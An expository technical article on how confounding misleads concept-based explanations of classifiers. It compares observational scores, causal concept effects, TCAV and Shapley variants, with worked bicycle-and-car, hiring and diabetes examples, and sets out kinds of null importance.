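# Confounding and zero causal effects in concept-based explanations of models

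## Concepts, concept scores and causal effects

A concept-based explanation describes the behaviour of a machine-learning model through properties that a person can name, such as the presence of a car in a photograph or the work experience in a CV. Many methods give each property a score meant to show how much it matters to the model's output. The score can mislead when properties occur together. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) imagine an image classifier trained on photographs in which cars and bicycles have a correlation of 0.8. The photographs are varied enough, and the classifier powerful enough, that it learns to recognise bicycles without relying on cars. Editing the cars out of the bicycle photographs hardly changes the output for "bicycle", but many explanation methods would still give "car" as a reason for that label.

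The classifier's output rises and falls with the presence of cars across the unaltered photographs, but changing only the cars would not change the output. A concept score is easy to misread when it measures the correlation and the reader assumes it measures the causal effect, or vice versa.

### What a concept is and what the score describes

*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka et al., 2026) defines a concept as a function that takes an input and returns a number between 0 and 1. Zero means the concept is absent, one means it is present, and values in between indicate degrees. For photographs, "has wheels" is such a function. The brightness of the top-left pixel also fits this definition, so the requirement that people can make sense of the property has to be added separately.

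The field uses the word "concept" more loosely. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), distinguishes four kinds: symbolic concepts, which people define in advance (a bird's beak, a colour); clusters of similar samples that a network forms by itself; prototypes taken from the training data; and phrases in a written description of a class. Questions about confounding are easiest to pose for symbolic concepts, because somebody has named the property and can check whether an input has it.

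Explanations use concepts because the raw inputs of most models are hard to explain things with. A weight on each pixel shows which parts of one picture matter, but people tend to think in groups of similar cases, as Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) point out in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) give the example of two cat pictures whose pixel maps highlight the ears, one more brightly than the other. It is hard to tell from these maps how much ears matter to the class "cat".

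A concept score relates a concept to an output of the model. Some other concept-based explanations instead tie a concept to a unit inside the network, or display the image regions that best represent it. An explanation that uses concept scores can be local or global. A local explanation concerns one input, such as how much one applicant's gender changed their hiring score. A global explanation concerns a whole class or the whole range of inputs, such as how much gender changes hiring scores in general.

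### From concepts to input to output

To define what it means for a concept to "matter", we need to know how it can affect the model's output. A diagram can show this with arrows from the concepts to the input and an arrow from the input to the output. No arrow goes directly from a concept to the output, because the bicycle can affect a fixed classifier only through the pixels.

Concepts can be treated as causes of an image. The pixels in a street photograph result from the bicycle that was there, the light and the camera angle. Goyal and colleagues borrow an older example about handwriting, in which a person's intention to write a 7 causes a hand movement, which leaves an image. Text works in much the same way. In the causal graph for restaurant reviews in *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), a diner's experience gives rise to opinions about food, service, ambiance and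 noise. These opinions shape the review, and a model predicts a rating from it.

The real bicycle and the prediction "bicycle" are different variables at opposite ends of the diagram. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) insist on this separation in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*. The input always causes the prediction, but it rarely makes sense to say that the input causes the true attribute, since the pixels in an image don't cause a bicycle to be in the street. Anyone who merges the two variables ends up explaining the world instead of the model, which may well be wrong about the world.

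Goyal and colleagues draw thin arrows from the concepts to the image and a thick arrow from the image to the output. The thick arrow is the model, which anyone who has it can run on any input as often as they like. The thin arrows stand for the process that produces the input, which involves streets, weather, optics and photographers' habits for a photograph, or a diner's experience and way of writing for a review. Nobody has a program that reproduces this process, and it ran only once for each photograph. Most of the difficulty in measuring a concept's effect therefore comes from the thin arrows. Once there is a photograph with the car properly removed, running the model on it takes a fraction of a second.

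There are exceptions. An experimenter who pastes a fixed picture of a car onto other pictures controls both halves of the diagram. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) also write their own process for producing texts, with a language model as the last step.

### Interventions, confounders and mediators

A structural causal model turns the diagram into equations. Each variable gets one equation, with its direct causes on the right-hand side along with a noise term for everything that the model leaves out. For photographs, Goyal and colleagues need only two:

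$$(C_0, C_1, \ldots, C_k) = h(\varepsilon_C)$$

$$I = g(C_0, C_1, \ldots, C_k, \varepsilon_I)$$

Here $C_0$ to $C_k$ are the concepts, $I$ is the image, and the two $\varepsilon$ terms are independent noise. The function $h$ determines which concepts occur together, $g$ generates an image from them, and the classifier $f$ takes the image and returns $f(I)$. These equations, with probabilities for the noise, specify a data-generating process. Each equation assigns an effect from its causes, so solving the image equation for the bicycle would not show that the image caused the bicycle.

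An intervention changes one of the assignments. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, writes it with the do-operator as $do(C_0 = a)$, which replaces the equation for $C_0$ with the constant $a$ and keeps every other equation. The concept then no longer depends on its usual causes. Selecting photographs that contain a car does not remove this dependence, because those photographs still reflect the circumstances in which cars appear.

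Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, explain the difference with a job-training programme. People with more education or stronger motivation are more likely to enrol, and they are also more likely to find work whether or not they enrol. Comparing participants with non-participants therefore mixes the benefit of the course with advantages the participants already had. If an outsider assigns the places instead, education and motivation still help people to find work, but they no longer influence who takes the course, so the comparison no longer mixes their effects with the benefit of the course.

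Education and motivation are confounders in this example, common causes that make enrolment and employment vary together beyond any effect of the course. In the photographs, a busy street could also be a confounder. It makes both a car and a bicycle more likely to appear, and the bicycle raises the classifier's output. The presence of a car is then correlated with the output, although neither affects the other.

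A mediator lies on the causal path between the treatment and the outcome. If gender influences education, and education influences a hiring score, then part of gender's effect on the score passes through education. A mediator differs from a confounder, but the two can look the same in data. Pearl notes that a common statistical definition counts a variable as a potential confounder if it is associated with both the treatment and the outcome, and a mediator also fits that description. Observational data alone cannot establish whether a variable is a confounder or a mediator, so analysts have to assume the direction of the causal arrows before they correct for anything.

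For the same model and concept, the effect can also depend on whether the intervention lets mediators change. Goyal and colleagues assume that one can set a single concept without changing the others, and they acknowledge that this may fail, for instance when two concepts exclude each other. When Toker and colleagues alter a concept that influences others in their causal graph, they let those others change as well before the language model writes the new text.

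### The observational difference, CaCE and ICaCE

The simplest score involves no intervention. Sort the inputs by whether they have the concept, average the model's output in each group, and subtract. Goyal and colleagues use this as a baseline under the name ConExp, for conditional expectation:

$$\mathrm{ConExp}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid C = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid C = 0]$$

The causal concept effect, CaCE, has the same form with the do-operator added:

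$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}_g[f(I) \mid do(C = 1)] - \mathbb{E}_g[f(I) \mid do(C = 0)]$$

Statisticians know this quantity as the average treatment effect. The treatment here is a concept and the outcome is a model's output.

A made-up example shows how much ConExp and CaCE can differ. Suppose half the photographs contain a car, half contain a bicycle, and the correlation between the two is 0.8, as in the original example. Then 90% of the photographs with a car also have a bicycle, compared with 10% of those without a car. Suppose also that the classifier's output for "bicycle" is 0.9 when there is a bicycle and 0.1 when there isn't, regardless of cars. The average output is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 for photographs with a car and 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 for the rest, so ConExp is the difference, 0.64. If someone instead adds a car to every scene, or removes the cars from every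 scene, half the scenes still contain a bicycle. The average output is 0.5 in both cases, so CaCE is zero.

The 0.64 accurately describes the outputs on this collection, and it is an error only if someone reads it as a measure of how much the classifier uses cars. Wang and colleagues give the general reason that the observed difference can depart from the interventional one. The observed difference averages each group over its own mix of background circumstances, while the interventional difference averages both groups over the mix in the whole population.

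The $g$ in the formula for CaCE indicates that the effect depends on the process that generates the images as well as on the classifier. For example, if a classifier responds to cars in dim street scenes but not in bright ones, its CaCE will vary with the proportion of dim scenes that the process generates. A reported CaCE is therefore incomplete without a description of the data-generating process.

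For a concept with more than two values, one picks two values, $c$ and $c'$, and computes the effect of changing the concept from one to the other. If the model has several classes, the effect is a vector with one entry per class. For a two-class model that outputs probabilities, the two entries are equal in size and opposite in sign, so a single number is enough.

Both of these are global scores. The local counterpart is the individual causal concept effect, ICaCE, which Abraham and colleagues define for one input at a time. In the notation of Toker and colleagues it reads:

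$$\mathrm{ICaCE}_f(x_\varepsilon, c \to c') = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(C = c', \mathcal{E} = \varepsilon)] - f(x_\varepsilon)$$

The symbol $\varepsilon$ stands for all the background circumstances that led to the input $x_\varepsilon$, which stay fixed while the concept changes. In a toy example from Abraham and colleagues, a review praises the lobster and the decor and complains about a rude waiter. Its counterfactual input is the review that the same evening would have produced if the lobster had been terrible. One runs the model on both texts and takes the difference between the outputs. The formula takes an expectation because the same circumstances might have led to several wordings. If the generating process is deterministic once $\varepsilon$ is fixed, only one wording is possible, and the difference is exactly the individual effect. Averaging such differences over many inputs gives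 an estimate of CaCE.

Statisticians distrust individual effects because a person either takes a training course or does not, so nobody ever sees both outcomes. A model can process both versions of a review, which makes both outcomes observable, but the second version of the review is usually missing.

### TCAV

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) instead uses the network's internal activations. Kim and colleagues illustrate it with the concept "striped" and the class "zebra".

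1. Collect inputs that show the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a second set of random photographs. Neither set has to come from the model's training data.
2. Choose a layer $l$ of the network. Feed in both sets and record the layer's activations $f_l(x)$, which form a list of numbers for each photograph.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. Its boundary is a flat surface in the space of activations. The vector at right angles to that surface, pointing towards the striped examples, is the concept activation vector $v_C^l$.
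4. Take each input $x$ that has the class label $k$, here "zebra", and compute how the class score responds to a tiny step from its activations along that vector.
5. Count the share of inputs for which the response is positive.

Step 4 is a directional derivative. If $h_{l,k}$ denotes the remainder of the network, from layer $l$ up to the raw score for class $k$, then

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l$$

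and the final score averages an indicator over the $n_k$ inputs $x_1, \ldots, x_{n_k}$ labelled $k$. The indicator, written $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$, is 1 where the response is positive and 0 elsewhere:

$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i=1}^{n_k} \mathbf{1}\left[S_{C,k,l}(x_i) > 0\right]$$

Step 3 produces a vector for any set of pictures, even if the pictures have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, each time against fresh random photographs, and apply a two-sided t-test to the resulting scores. They accept the concept as related to the class only if the test rejects the hypothesis that the average score is 0.5.

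The neutral value of TCAV is therefore 0.5, whereas for ConExp and CaCE it is zero. A TCAV score of 0 means that the step towards "striped" didn't raise the zebra score for any zebra. Usually it means that the step lowered the score for all of them, which is a strong result rather than a sign of no effect. TCAV also ignores the size of the response, because step 5 uses only the signs, so a concept that raises every zebra's score very slightly still gets the maximum score of 1.

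TCAV requires access to the network's activations and gradients, while the other scores require only its outputs. TCAV nudges the activations along a direction that separates two sets of examples, rather than changing the stripes or cars in a picture, so it can give a high score to a concept that the model ignores.

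## Deciding what "no effect" should mean

A score of zero can mean that a concept has no effect on the model's output or that it has no effect on the true label the model is trying to predict. Readers need to know which is meant. Bjøru and colleagues distinguish the prediction from the true attribute, which they place in the causal diagram either as one of the concepts that shape the input or as another effect of those concepts.

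### The label and the output

Suppose a model reads CVs and predicts whether an applicant will do well in a job. The true label is how well the applicant does in the first year. A concept may or may not influence that performance, and the model may or may not use the concept.

| | The model uses the concept | The model ignores the concept |
|---|---|---|
| **It influences the true label** | Work experience, which makes people better at the job and raises their score | A second language, which helps with customers but appears in too few training CVs for the model to pick it up |
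| **It does not influence the true label** | A rowing club (a shortcut): applicants from wealthy schools often row, and they do well for other reasons | The font of the CV |

The second language affects performance but not the score, and the rowing club affects the score but not performance. We therefore can't infer a concept's effect on the label from its zero effect on the output, or vice versa.

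Bjøru and colleagues give a real example, a classifier that labels celebrity photographs as young or old. Turning someone's hair grey does not age them, so grey hair has zero effect on true age. But when an image generator gave grey hair to people the classifier had labelled young, the label changed to old with probability 0.318. (The grey-haired pictures looked worse than the others, which may have contributed.) The probability was 0.002 for adding glasses and 0.000 for removing make-up. These figures count only changes in the final label, so removing make-up could still have shifted the classifier's confidence.

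Grey hair is a consequence of age, which makes it a sensible cue and not a shortcut like the rowing club. A model can also have good reason to use a concept that has no connection with the label at all. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. In their simulated data the glucose reading is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, $Y$ is 1 if the patient has diabetes and $U$ is noise. Breakfast and diabetes are independent. A good model still has to know about the breakfast, because it must subtract the breakfast's contribution from the reading. With their numbers, a reading of 135 after an average breakfast ($C = 60$) means a 66% chance of diabetes. After a larger breakfast ($C = 85$), the same reading means a chance of about 3%. Statisticians call a variable like $C$ a suppressor.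 In image classification, lighting could play this role, as Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explainable AI needs formalization*.

### Five kinds of null

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, precisely define the ways in which a feature can be irrelevant. They call each one a null, by analogy with the null hypothesis in statistics. Below, $X_j$ is the feature, $X_{-j}$ is all the others, $f$ is a prediction function and $Y$ is a response. Their definitions concern input features, and they mention learned concepts only as a possible extension. The last column extends the definitions to a human-named concept.

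| Null | Definition for a feature | Meaning for a concept |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | $f(x) = g(x_{-j})$ for all $x$, for some function $g$ | Changing the concept, with everything else in the input unchanged, never changes the output (an unused concept) |
| Marginal statistical | $Y \perp X_j$ | Knowing whether the concept is present tells us nothing about the response |
| Conditional statistical | $Y \perp X_j \mid X_{-j}$ | It tells us nothing once we know the other concepts |
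| Risk-based | $R^*_{-j} = R^*$ | The best predictor of a chosen type does equally well without information about the concept |
| Causal | $P(Y \mid do(X_j = x))$ is the same for every $x$ | Setting the concept by intervention does not change how the response is distributed |

The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of". $R^*$ is the lowest average error that any predictor in the chosen class can reach, and $R^*_{-j}$ is the lowest that any predictor in the class can reach without the feature.

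The functional null also has weaker, local versions. A feature can be irrelevant in the neighbourhood of one input, or merely have a derivative of zero at that input. A global null implies the local ones, but we can infer little about the rest of the function from a derivative of zero at one input.

The response $Y$ can be the true label or the model's output, so the marginal, conditional and causal nulls each come in two versions. The functional null concerns only the model. The risk-based null concerns the label and a class of models, such as all linear models, and it can hold even when the model being examined relies heavily on the feature.

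A concept that is marginally null for the output has an observational difference (ConExp) of zero, and one that is causally null for the output has a causal concept effect (CaCE) of zero. A zero score does not imply the corresponding null, because both scores compare averages. A concept may change only the spread of the outputs, or raise some outputs and lower others by the same amount.

### What is different about concepts

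In a table, one can change an applicant's age and leave the other columns alone, but a photograph has no separate column for a concept such as "car". Bjøru and colleagues write the process that generates an input as $x = \alpha(z, w)$, where $z$ is the list of named concepts and $w$ is everything else that varies between inputs. A concept is functionally null if changing it, with the other concepts and $w$ held fixed, never changes the model's output on $\alpha(z, w)$. Testing this requires an approximation of $\alpha$, and any error in the approximation can make an unused concept look used.

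The framework also assumes that $z$ and $w$ are independent. Suppose cars produce exhaust haze, but haze is not on the list of concepts. An edit that adds a car and leaves $w$ unchanged will then miss part of a real car's effect on the picture. If haze is on the list, one must still choose whether to let it change with the car, which gives the total effect, or hold it fixed, which gives the direct effect.

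Conditional nulls also depend on what counts as "all the other features", which has no fixed meaning for concepts. A dataset of CVs has a definite set of columns, but there is no complete list of the concepts in a photograph. Adding "busy street" to the concepts being conditioned on could turn "car" from relevant into null, even with the same classifier and photographs. Conditioning on the entire photograph would make every concept null, because the photograph determines the classifier's output.

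Some concepts also overlap by definition. Nearly every picture of a bicycle has wheels, so the data contain few cases that could separate "bicycle" from "has wheels". This redundancy is a main reason why different definitions of "no effect" give different results.

### When the zeros agree

Raskutti and colleagues prove that the functional and conditional nulls agree if the features fully determine the response and no feature is redundant. Their proof also requires some technical conditions on the function's smoothness and the feature's range of values. For a concept with only two values, if the response depends only on the concepts and both values still occur when all the other concepts are held fixed, then any difference in response between the two values must show up in the data.

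The ordinary input features of a fixed model fully determine its output, so redundancy is the main worry. Concepts raise a further problem because they don't fully determine the output, which also depends on camera angle, background and the rest of $w$.

Redundancy can hide a feature that the model plainly uses. Suppose two features are always equal in the data and the model averages them:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2$$

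Once we know one feature, the other adds no information, so both are conditionally null. Yet $f(0,0) = 0$ and $f(2,0) = 1$, so the function depends on $x_1$, and by symmetry on $x_2$. We can't learn this from the data because the input $(2,0)$ never occurs in them. Similarly, if every bicycle in a collection of photographs has a rider, we can't tell from the photographs alone whether a classifier responds to the bicycle or the rider, and we have to produce a picture of a bicycle without a rider to find out.

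The risk-based and conditional nulls agree if the class of predictors contains the true relationship and only the true probabilities minimize the error measure. Squared error does not meet the second condition, because it only tests whether the feature changes the average response. A class of linear predictors may not meet the first. For example, let $Y = X_1^2$ and $X_2 = X_1^2$. The second feature contains no information that the first lacks, so it is conditionally null, but removing it increases a linear predictor's error because the predictor cannot compute $X_1^2$ from $X_1$.

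Randomisation makes the marginal and causal nulls agree. If someone inserts cars into photographs chosen at random, cars are no longer associated with bicycles, and ConExp equals CaCE. The proof also requires that photographs occur both with and without a car, and that the model responds to a car already in the picture as it would to an inserted one. The second condition is doubtful if the car is badly pasted.

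Without randomisation, a mediator is enough to make the causal null differ from the conditional null. Suppose gender influences education, and a hiring model takes only education as input. Gender is conditionally null because, given education, it adds no information about the score. It is also functionally null because it is not an input to the model. But an intervention on gender would change education and therefore the score, so gender is not causally null.

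Independence among the features gives an agreement in one direction only. If $X_j$ is independent of the other features and conditionally null, it is also marginally null. The reverse fails for a response that is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads. Either coin on its own leaves the chance at one half, but the two together determine the response. (Another example that the paper offers for this point does not work. The response there equals one of the features, so the other adds nothing once we know the first.)

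### What a zero from each method establishes

Even when a method is designed around a particular definition of a null feature, a score of zero may not prove that a feature meets that definition. Raskutti and colleagues find that many methods guarantee a score of zero for null features but may also give zero to features that aren't null. Saliency maps, which show how steeply the output changes with each pixel, have this limitation. On images of the digit 0 that a classifier recognised with near certainty, the maps were almost blank because the output had levelled off and its derivatives were close to zero.

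Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) does better in principle. It compares the error with and without a feature, so its population value is zero exactly when the feature is risk-null. Some Shapley-based scores lack even the one-way guarantee that a risk-null feature scores zero. Suppose each feature affects the next in a chain that leads to the response. An early feature doesn't improve predictions once the last one is known, but the risk-based Shapley score still gives it credit because the score also averages over cases in which the last feature is unavailable.

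TCAV, which they do not classify, most resembles the functional methods because it uses derivatives, but it can still give a high score to a concept the model does not use.

To see how much the definition of a null feature matters, Raskutti and colleagues simulated ten data-generating mechanisms, each with 18 features, of which six have a designed role and twelve are pure noise. They gave methods that explain a prediction function the true function, so a badly trained model could not distort the comparison. They then measured the share of total importance that each method gave to null features. Because they changed only the definition of null, the same scores could look accurate under one definition and poor under another.

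In one mechanism, each feature that drives the response is closely correlated with a proxy that does not drive it. Correlation gave the proxies substantial importance. Knockoffs, a method that compares each feature with an artificial stand-in, pushed the proxies' importance to zero, and did so more reliably with more data. Correlation was right here if the question is whether a proxy goes together with the response, and knockoffs were right if the question is whether the proxy adds anything.

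In another mechanism, the response depends on the average of two near-copies. Integrated gradients, which adds up derivatives along a path from a baseline to the input, gave high importance to both. LOCO gave little to either, because the remaining copy makes up for the missing one, and estimation error gave the noise features scores of similar size. The paper classifies the second copy as causally null, but in its own formula changing either copy changes the response. A LOCO score near zero is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't use a feature with a near-duplicate.

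The same problem appeared in real data. The team trained a classifier to distinguish two types of breast tumour from 300 molecular measurements on 461 samples, and applied twelve importance methods. MinSHAP, which takes a feature's smallest contribution in any context, assigned zero to all 300. The measurements are highly correlated, and the median feature's strongest correlation with any other was 0.72. The protein beta-catenin scored high on integrated gradients because the predicted probability changes sharply with it, but knockoffs gave no evidence that it adds information beyond the other measurements.

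### True to the model or true to the data

Disagreement over which zero is right has been especially persistent for Shapley values, which score how much each input feature contributed to one particular output. To compute one, reveal the features one at a time, record how much the expected output changes when the feature's turn comes, and average over all possible orders. The difficulty is what to assume about the features that are still hidden. If $S$ is the set of revealed features and $\bar{S}$ the rest, there are two main options:

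$$v_{\mathrm{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S] \qquad v_{\mathrm{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$$

The conditional version fills in hidden features with values that tend to accompany the revealed ones. The interventional version, also called marginal, draws them without regard to the revealed values.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows the difference with the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, where each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. For an input where both are 1, revealing $x_2$ first in the conditional version raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, because $x_2$ determines $x_1$. Revealing it second adds nothing. The conditional version therefore attributes 0.25 to $x_2$, the average over the two orders, although the function never uses $x_2$, while the interventional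 version attributes zero.

Janzing and colleagues conclude from this that the interventional version is the right one. They distinguish the properties of the real object from the numbers entered into the algorithm. One can change those numbers freely to find out what the algorithm does with them, whatever the causal relations among the real properties. One needs to know only that the inputs determine the output. They therefore opposed efforts to "improve" SHAP, a widely used package for computing Shapley values, with better estimates of the conditional version.

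They also tested both versions on linear models, where they took a feature's true contribution to be its coefficient times its distance from the mean. The interventional version came closer to this value. That won't persuade people who favor the other version, because defining the true contribution this way already assumes that a feature with a coefficient of zero contributes nothing.

The main objection to the interventional version is that it feeds the model impossible inputs, such as an adult's height with a toddler's weight. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recounts that Aas, Jullum and Løland raised this objection in the context of risk management, arguing that the model's behaviour at such points produces implausibly large scores for highly correlated features. On this view, a score should describe how the model behaves on inputs it will receive in practice.

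Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and conditional scores depends on the application. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from four features, such as age and blood pressure, and left out body mass index. Body mass index had an interventional score of zero but a nonzero conditional score, because it is correlated with features the model uses. Adding it to the explanation also lowered the scores of the other features, so a conditional score depends on which features the analyst lists.

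They then compared the versions on two practical tasks:

- **Loans.** They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and reset them one at a time to the average. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. A rejected applicant wants to know what would change this model's decision, and resetting a feature that the model ignores cannot do that.
- **Genes.** They took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The model was a lasso, a linear method that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes, because they gave credit to relevant genes that the lasso had dropped.

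The gene result supports using conditional scores to shortlist genes for further tests, but the same mechanism can credit irrelevant genes that correlate with relevant ones. An elastic net, a linear model that itself spreads weight over correlated features, also did well with interventional scores. It took seconds to fit, while the preparation for the conditional scores took six hours.

"True to the data" is also a slightly misleading name. The conditional score for body mass index describes how the model's output is associated with body mass index in the population, not whether body mass index affects mortality. Both versions explain the model's output rather than the true label.

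Haufe and colleagues want explanations to be informative about the label. As a minimum requirement, they propose that a feature should get a non-zero score only if it is statistically associated with the label. They report that many popular methods, including both versions of SHAP, fail this requirement because they give non-zero scores to suppressors. In their view, such scores can't reliably support their intended uses, from debugging to scientific discovery.

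In the diabetes example, ordinary Shapley values give a large breakfast a negative score, as if it protected against diabetes. Martin and Haufe correct this by treating the other features as set by intervention when they assess the breakfast, which makes its score exactly zero. The correction requires the causal graph behind the data. It also assumes that each variable keeps the same meaning throughout the dataset. They say this is typically not true of images, so the correction offers little immediate help with concepts in photographs.

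A defender of the interventional version could answer that the breakfast does change the model's output and that somebody debugging the model should know this. That seems right, even if the breakfast has no bearing on diabetes. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, likewise holds that the two versions estimate different quantities. Gnasso calls the choice between them unsettled and notes that recent releases of common software default to the interventional one. The versions agree when the features are independent.

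Janzing and colleagues' argument relies on being able to set an input to any value. Applying it to concepts takes an extra step, because changing a concept requires a new picture. The edit may be unrealistic, which raises a concern similar to the one about impossible inputs.

### Which zero to ask for

For an auditor who suspects that a hiring model rewards rowing, "no effect" should mean that the output stays the same when only the rowing club changes. This is the functional null, and in practice the evidence for it would be individual effects close to zero on many different CVs. A ConExp of zero would not be enough, because the model might reward rowing while rowers happen to have less work experience, which could offset the reward. Retraining the model without the rowing club would test the retrained model, not the one under audit.

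A scientist who uses a model to study a disease needs "no effect" to mean no effect on the label. The causal null is the relevant one if the scientist wants to find a gene worth altering, and a randomised experiment is the most direct way to test it. The conditional null fits better if the scientist wants to know whether a gene carries information that the others lack. Showing that a gene has no effect on one trained model's output doesn't establish either null, because the model may have relied on a correlated gene instead.

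Raskutti and colleagues show that common fairness criteria each require a different kind of null, so a fairness reviewer has more nulls to choose from. The examples here use gender and the hiring model.

| Criterion | Kind of null | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Marginal, for the output | Men and women have the same distribution of scores |
| Equalised odds | Conditional on the true label | The same holds among applicants who would perform equally well |
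| Equality of opportunity | Conditional on a positive label | The same holds among applicants who would do well |
| Proxy fairness | Conditional, with gender as the response | No feature of the CV reveals anything about gender that the others don't |
| Individual fairness | Local functional | Changing gender alone does not change the score of a given CV |
| Counterfactual fairness | Causal, for the output | Setting everyone's gender by intervention does not change the distribution of scores |

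In this form, counterfactual fairness compares whole populations. An intervention could raise some applicants' scores and lower others' without changing the overall distribution, so a reviewer who cares about each applicant needs every individual effect to be zero.

The hiring model that uses only education passes the individual test because it never uses gender, but it fails the counterfactual test if gender influences education. A reviewer has to decide whether that influence is unfair, since this can't be determined from a score.

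Requiring a functional zero can even make matters worse. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model uses age to subtract the normal level, so in the ideal case its predictions are independent of age. If a reviewer has age removed from the inputs, the model can no longer make this correction, and older patients get higher risk scores only because their normal blood pressure is higher.

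## Why a concept the model ignores can get a high score

An unused concept can still get a high score, because most methods compare inputs that also differ in other ways.

In the bicycle example, the observational difference (ConExp) for "car" is 0.64, while the causal concept effect (CaCE) is 0. To see where the 0.64 comes from, write $\tau$ for the effect of each concept on the output. If the two effects simply add up, and nothing else that the classifier uses is related to cars, then

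$$\mathrm{ConExp}(\text{car}) = \tau_{\text{car}} + \tau_{\text{bicycle}} \times \left[P(\text{bicycle} \mid \text{car}) - P(\text{bicycle} \mid \text{no car})\right]$$

The classifier's output is 0.9 with a bicycle and 0.1 without one, and bicycles appear in 90% of the photographs with a car and 10% of the rest. The average output is therefore 0 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 higher for photographs with a car. The 0 is the effect of cars on the output, and statisticians call the second term omitted-variable bias. This bias depends on how much the classifier relies on bicycles and how much more often they appear with cars than without, but not on how cars affect the output.

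Collecting more photographs doesn't help, because the estimate converges to 0.64. Improving the classifier raises the false score for "car". If its outputs were 0.99 and 0.01, the score would be 0.98 × 0.8 = 0.78.

### A car vector that points partly at bicycles

TCAV looks at the network's internal activations instead of comparing average outputs, but the same correlation can mislead it. Suppose one layer of the network records cars along one axis and bicycles along another, at right angles to it. A photograph with only a car has activations of about (1, 0), one with only a bicycle about (0, 1), and one with both about (1, 1), plus a little noise. The rest of the network ignores the first number and computes the raw class score from the second:

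$$h(a) = 4.39\,a_2 - 2.20$$

The logistic function then turns this score into the outputs of 0.9 and 0.1. The true direction for "car" is (1, 0), and a step in that direction leaves the score unchanged.

The simplest estimate of the car concept vector is the average activations for photographs with cars minus the average for photographs without them. These averages are (1, 0.9) and (0, 0.1), so the difference is (1, 0.8), or one unit of car plus 0.8 units of bicycle. A step in this direction raises the bicycle score for every photograph, so TCAV is 1, its maximum.

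The step raises the score by 4.39 × 0.8 = 3.5, which equals ConExp computed on raw scores instead of outputs. The two are equal whenever the score is a linear function of the layer's activations. In that case, TCAV with a difference-of-means vector gives only the sign of ConExp.

TCAV normally takes its vector from a trained linear classifier, often called a probe. One such probe is linear discriminant analysis. In this example, it divides each number in (1, 0.8) by how much that coordinate varies among photographs of the same group. Let the noise have a variance of 0.01. The car coordinate then has a variance of 0.01 within each group. The bicycle coordinate has a variance of 0.10, because each group contains some photographs with bicycles and some without, which adds 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The probe's direction is therefore

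$$\left(\frac{1}{0.01},\ \frac{0.8}{0.10}\right) = (100,\ 8)$$

This is less than 5 degrees from the true car direction, compared with 39 degrees for the difference of means. A step of the same length now raises the bicycle score about one-eighth as much. But the bicycle score still rises for every photograph, and TCAV counts only the signs of the changes, so the TCAV score is still 1.

TCAV's significance test doesn't catch this. If the car vector were right apart from random error, it would tilt slightly towards bicycles in some training runs and slightly away from them in others. The TCAV score would be 1 in some runs and 0 in others, averaging near the neutral value of 0.5. Here the correlation tilts the vector towards bicycles in nearly every run, so the test finds a highly significant result.

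The probe's direction also becomes less accurate as the layer encodes cars less clearly. With a noise variance of 0.25, the direction is about (4, 2.4), which is 30 degrees off. If a late layer no longer encodes cars at all, the probe can predict a car only from the bicycle. The "car" vector then points along the bicycle axis, and the probe's predictions are still correct for 90% of photographs.

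In this example, the problem would disappear if bicycles were equally common in the two sets of photographs, because the difference of means would then be (1, 0). In practice, one would have to balance everything the model uses, including things nobody has thought to label.

### Patterns and filters

Neuroscientists faced a similar problem when they interpreted classifiers of brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) distinguished two kinds of vector in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. A filter is a set of weights for extracting a signal from the data, such as the weights of a trained probe. A pattern shows how strongly the signal appears in each measurement.

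Their simplest example has two channels. The first records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and the second records only the heartbeat. The best way to recover the brain signal is to subtract the second channel from the first, so the filter is (1, −1). The pattern is (1, 0), because the brain signal appears only in the first channel. Someone who read the filter's weights as a map of the brain signal would wrongly conclude that the second channel contains it.

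For a single signal, one can convert a filter $w$ into a pattern $a$ by multiplying it by the covariance matrix of the data, $\Sigma_x$:

$$a \propto \Sigma_x w$$

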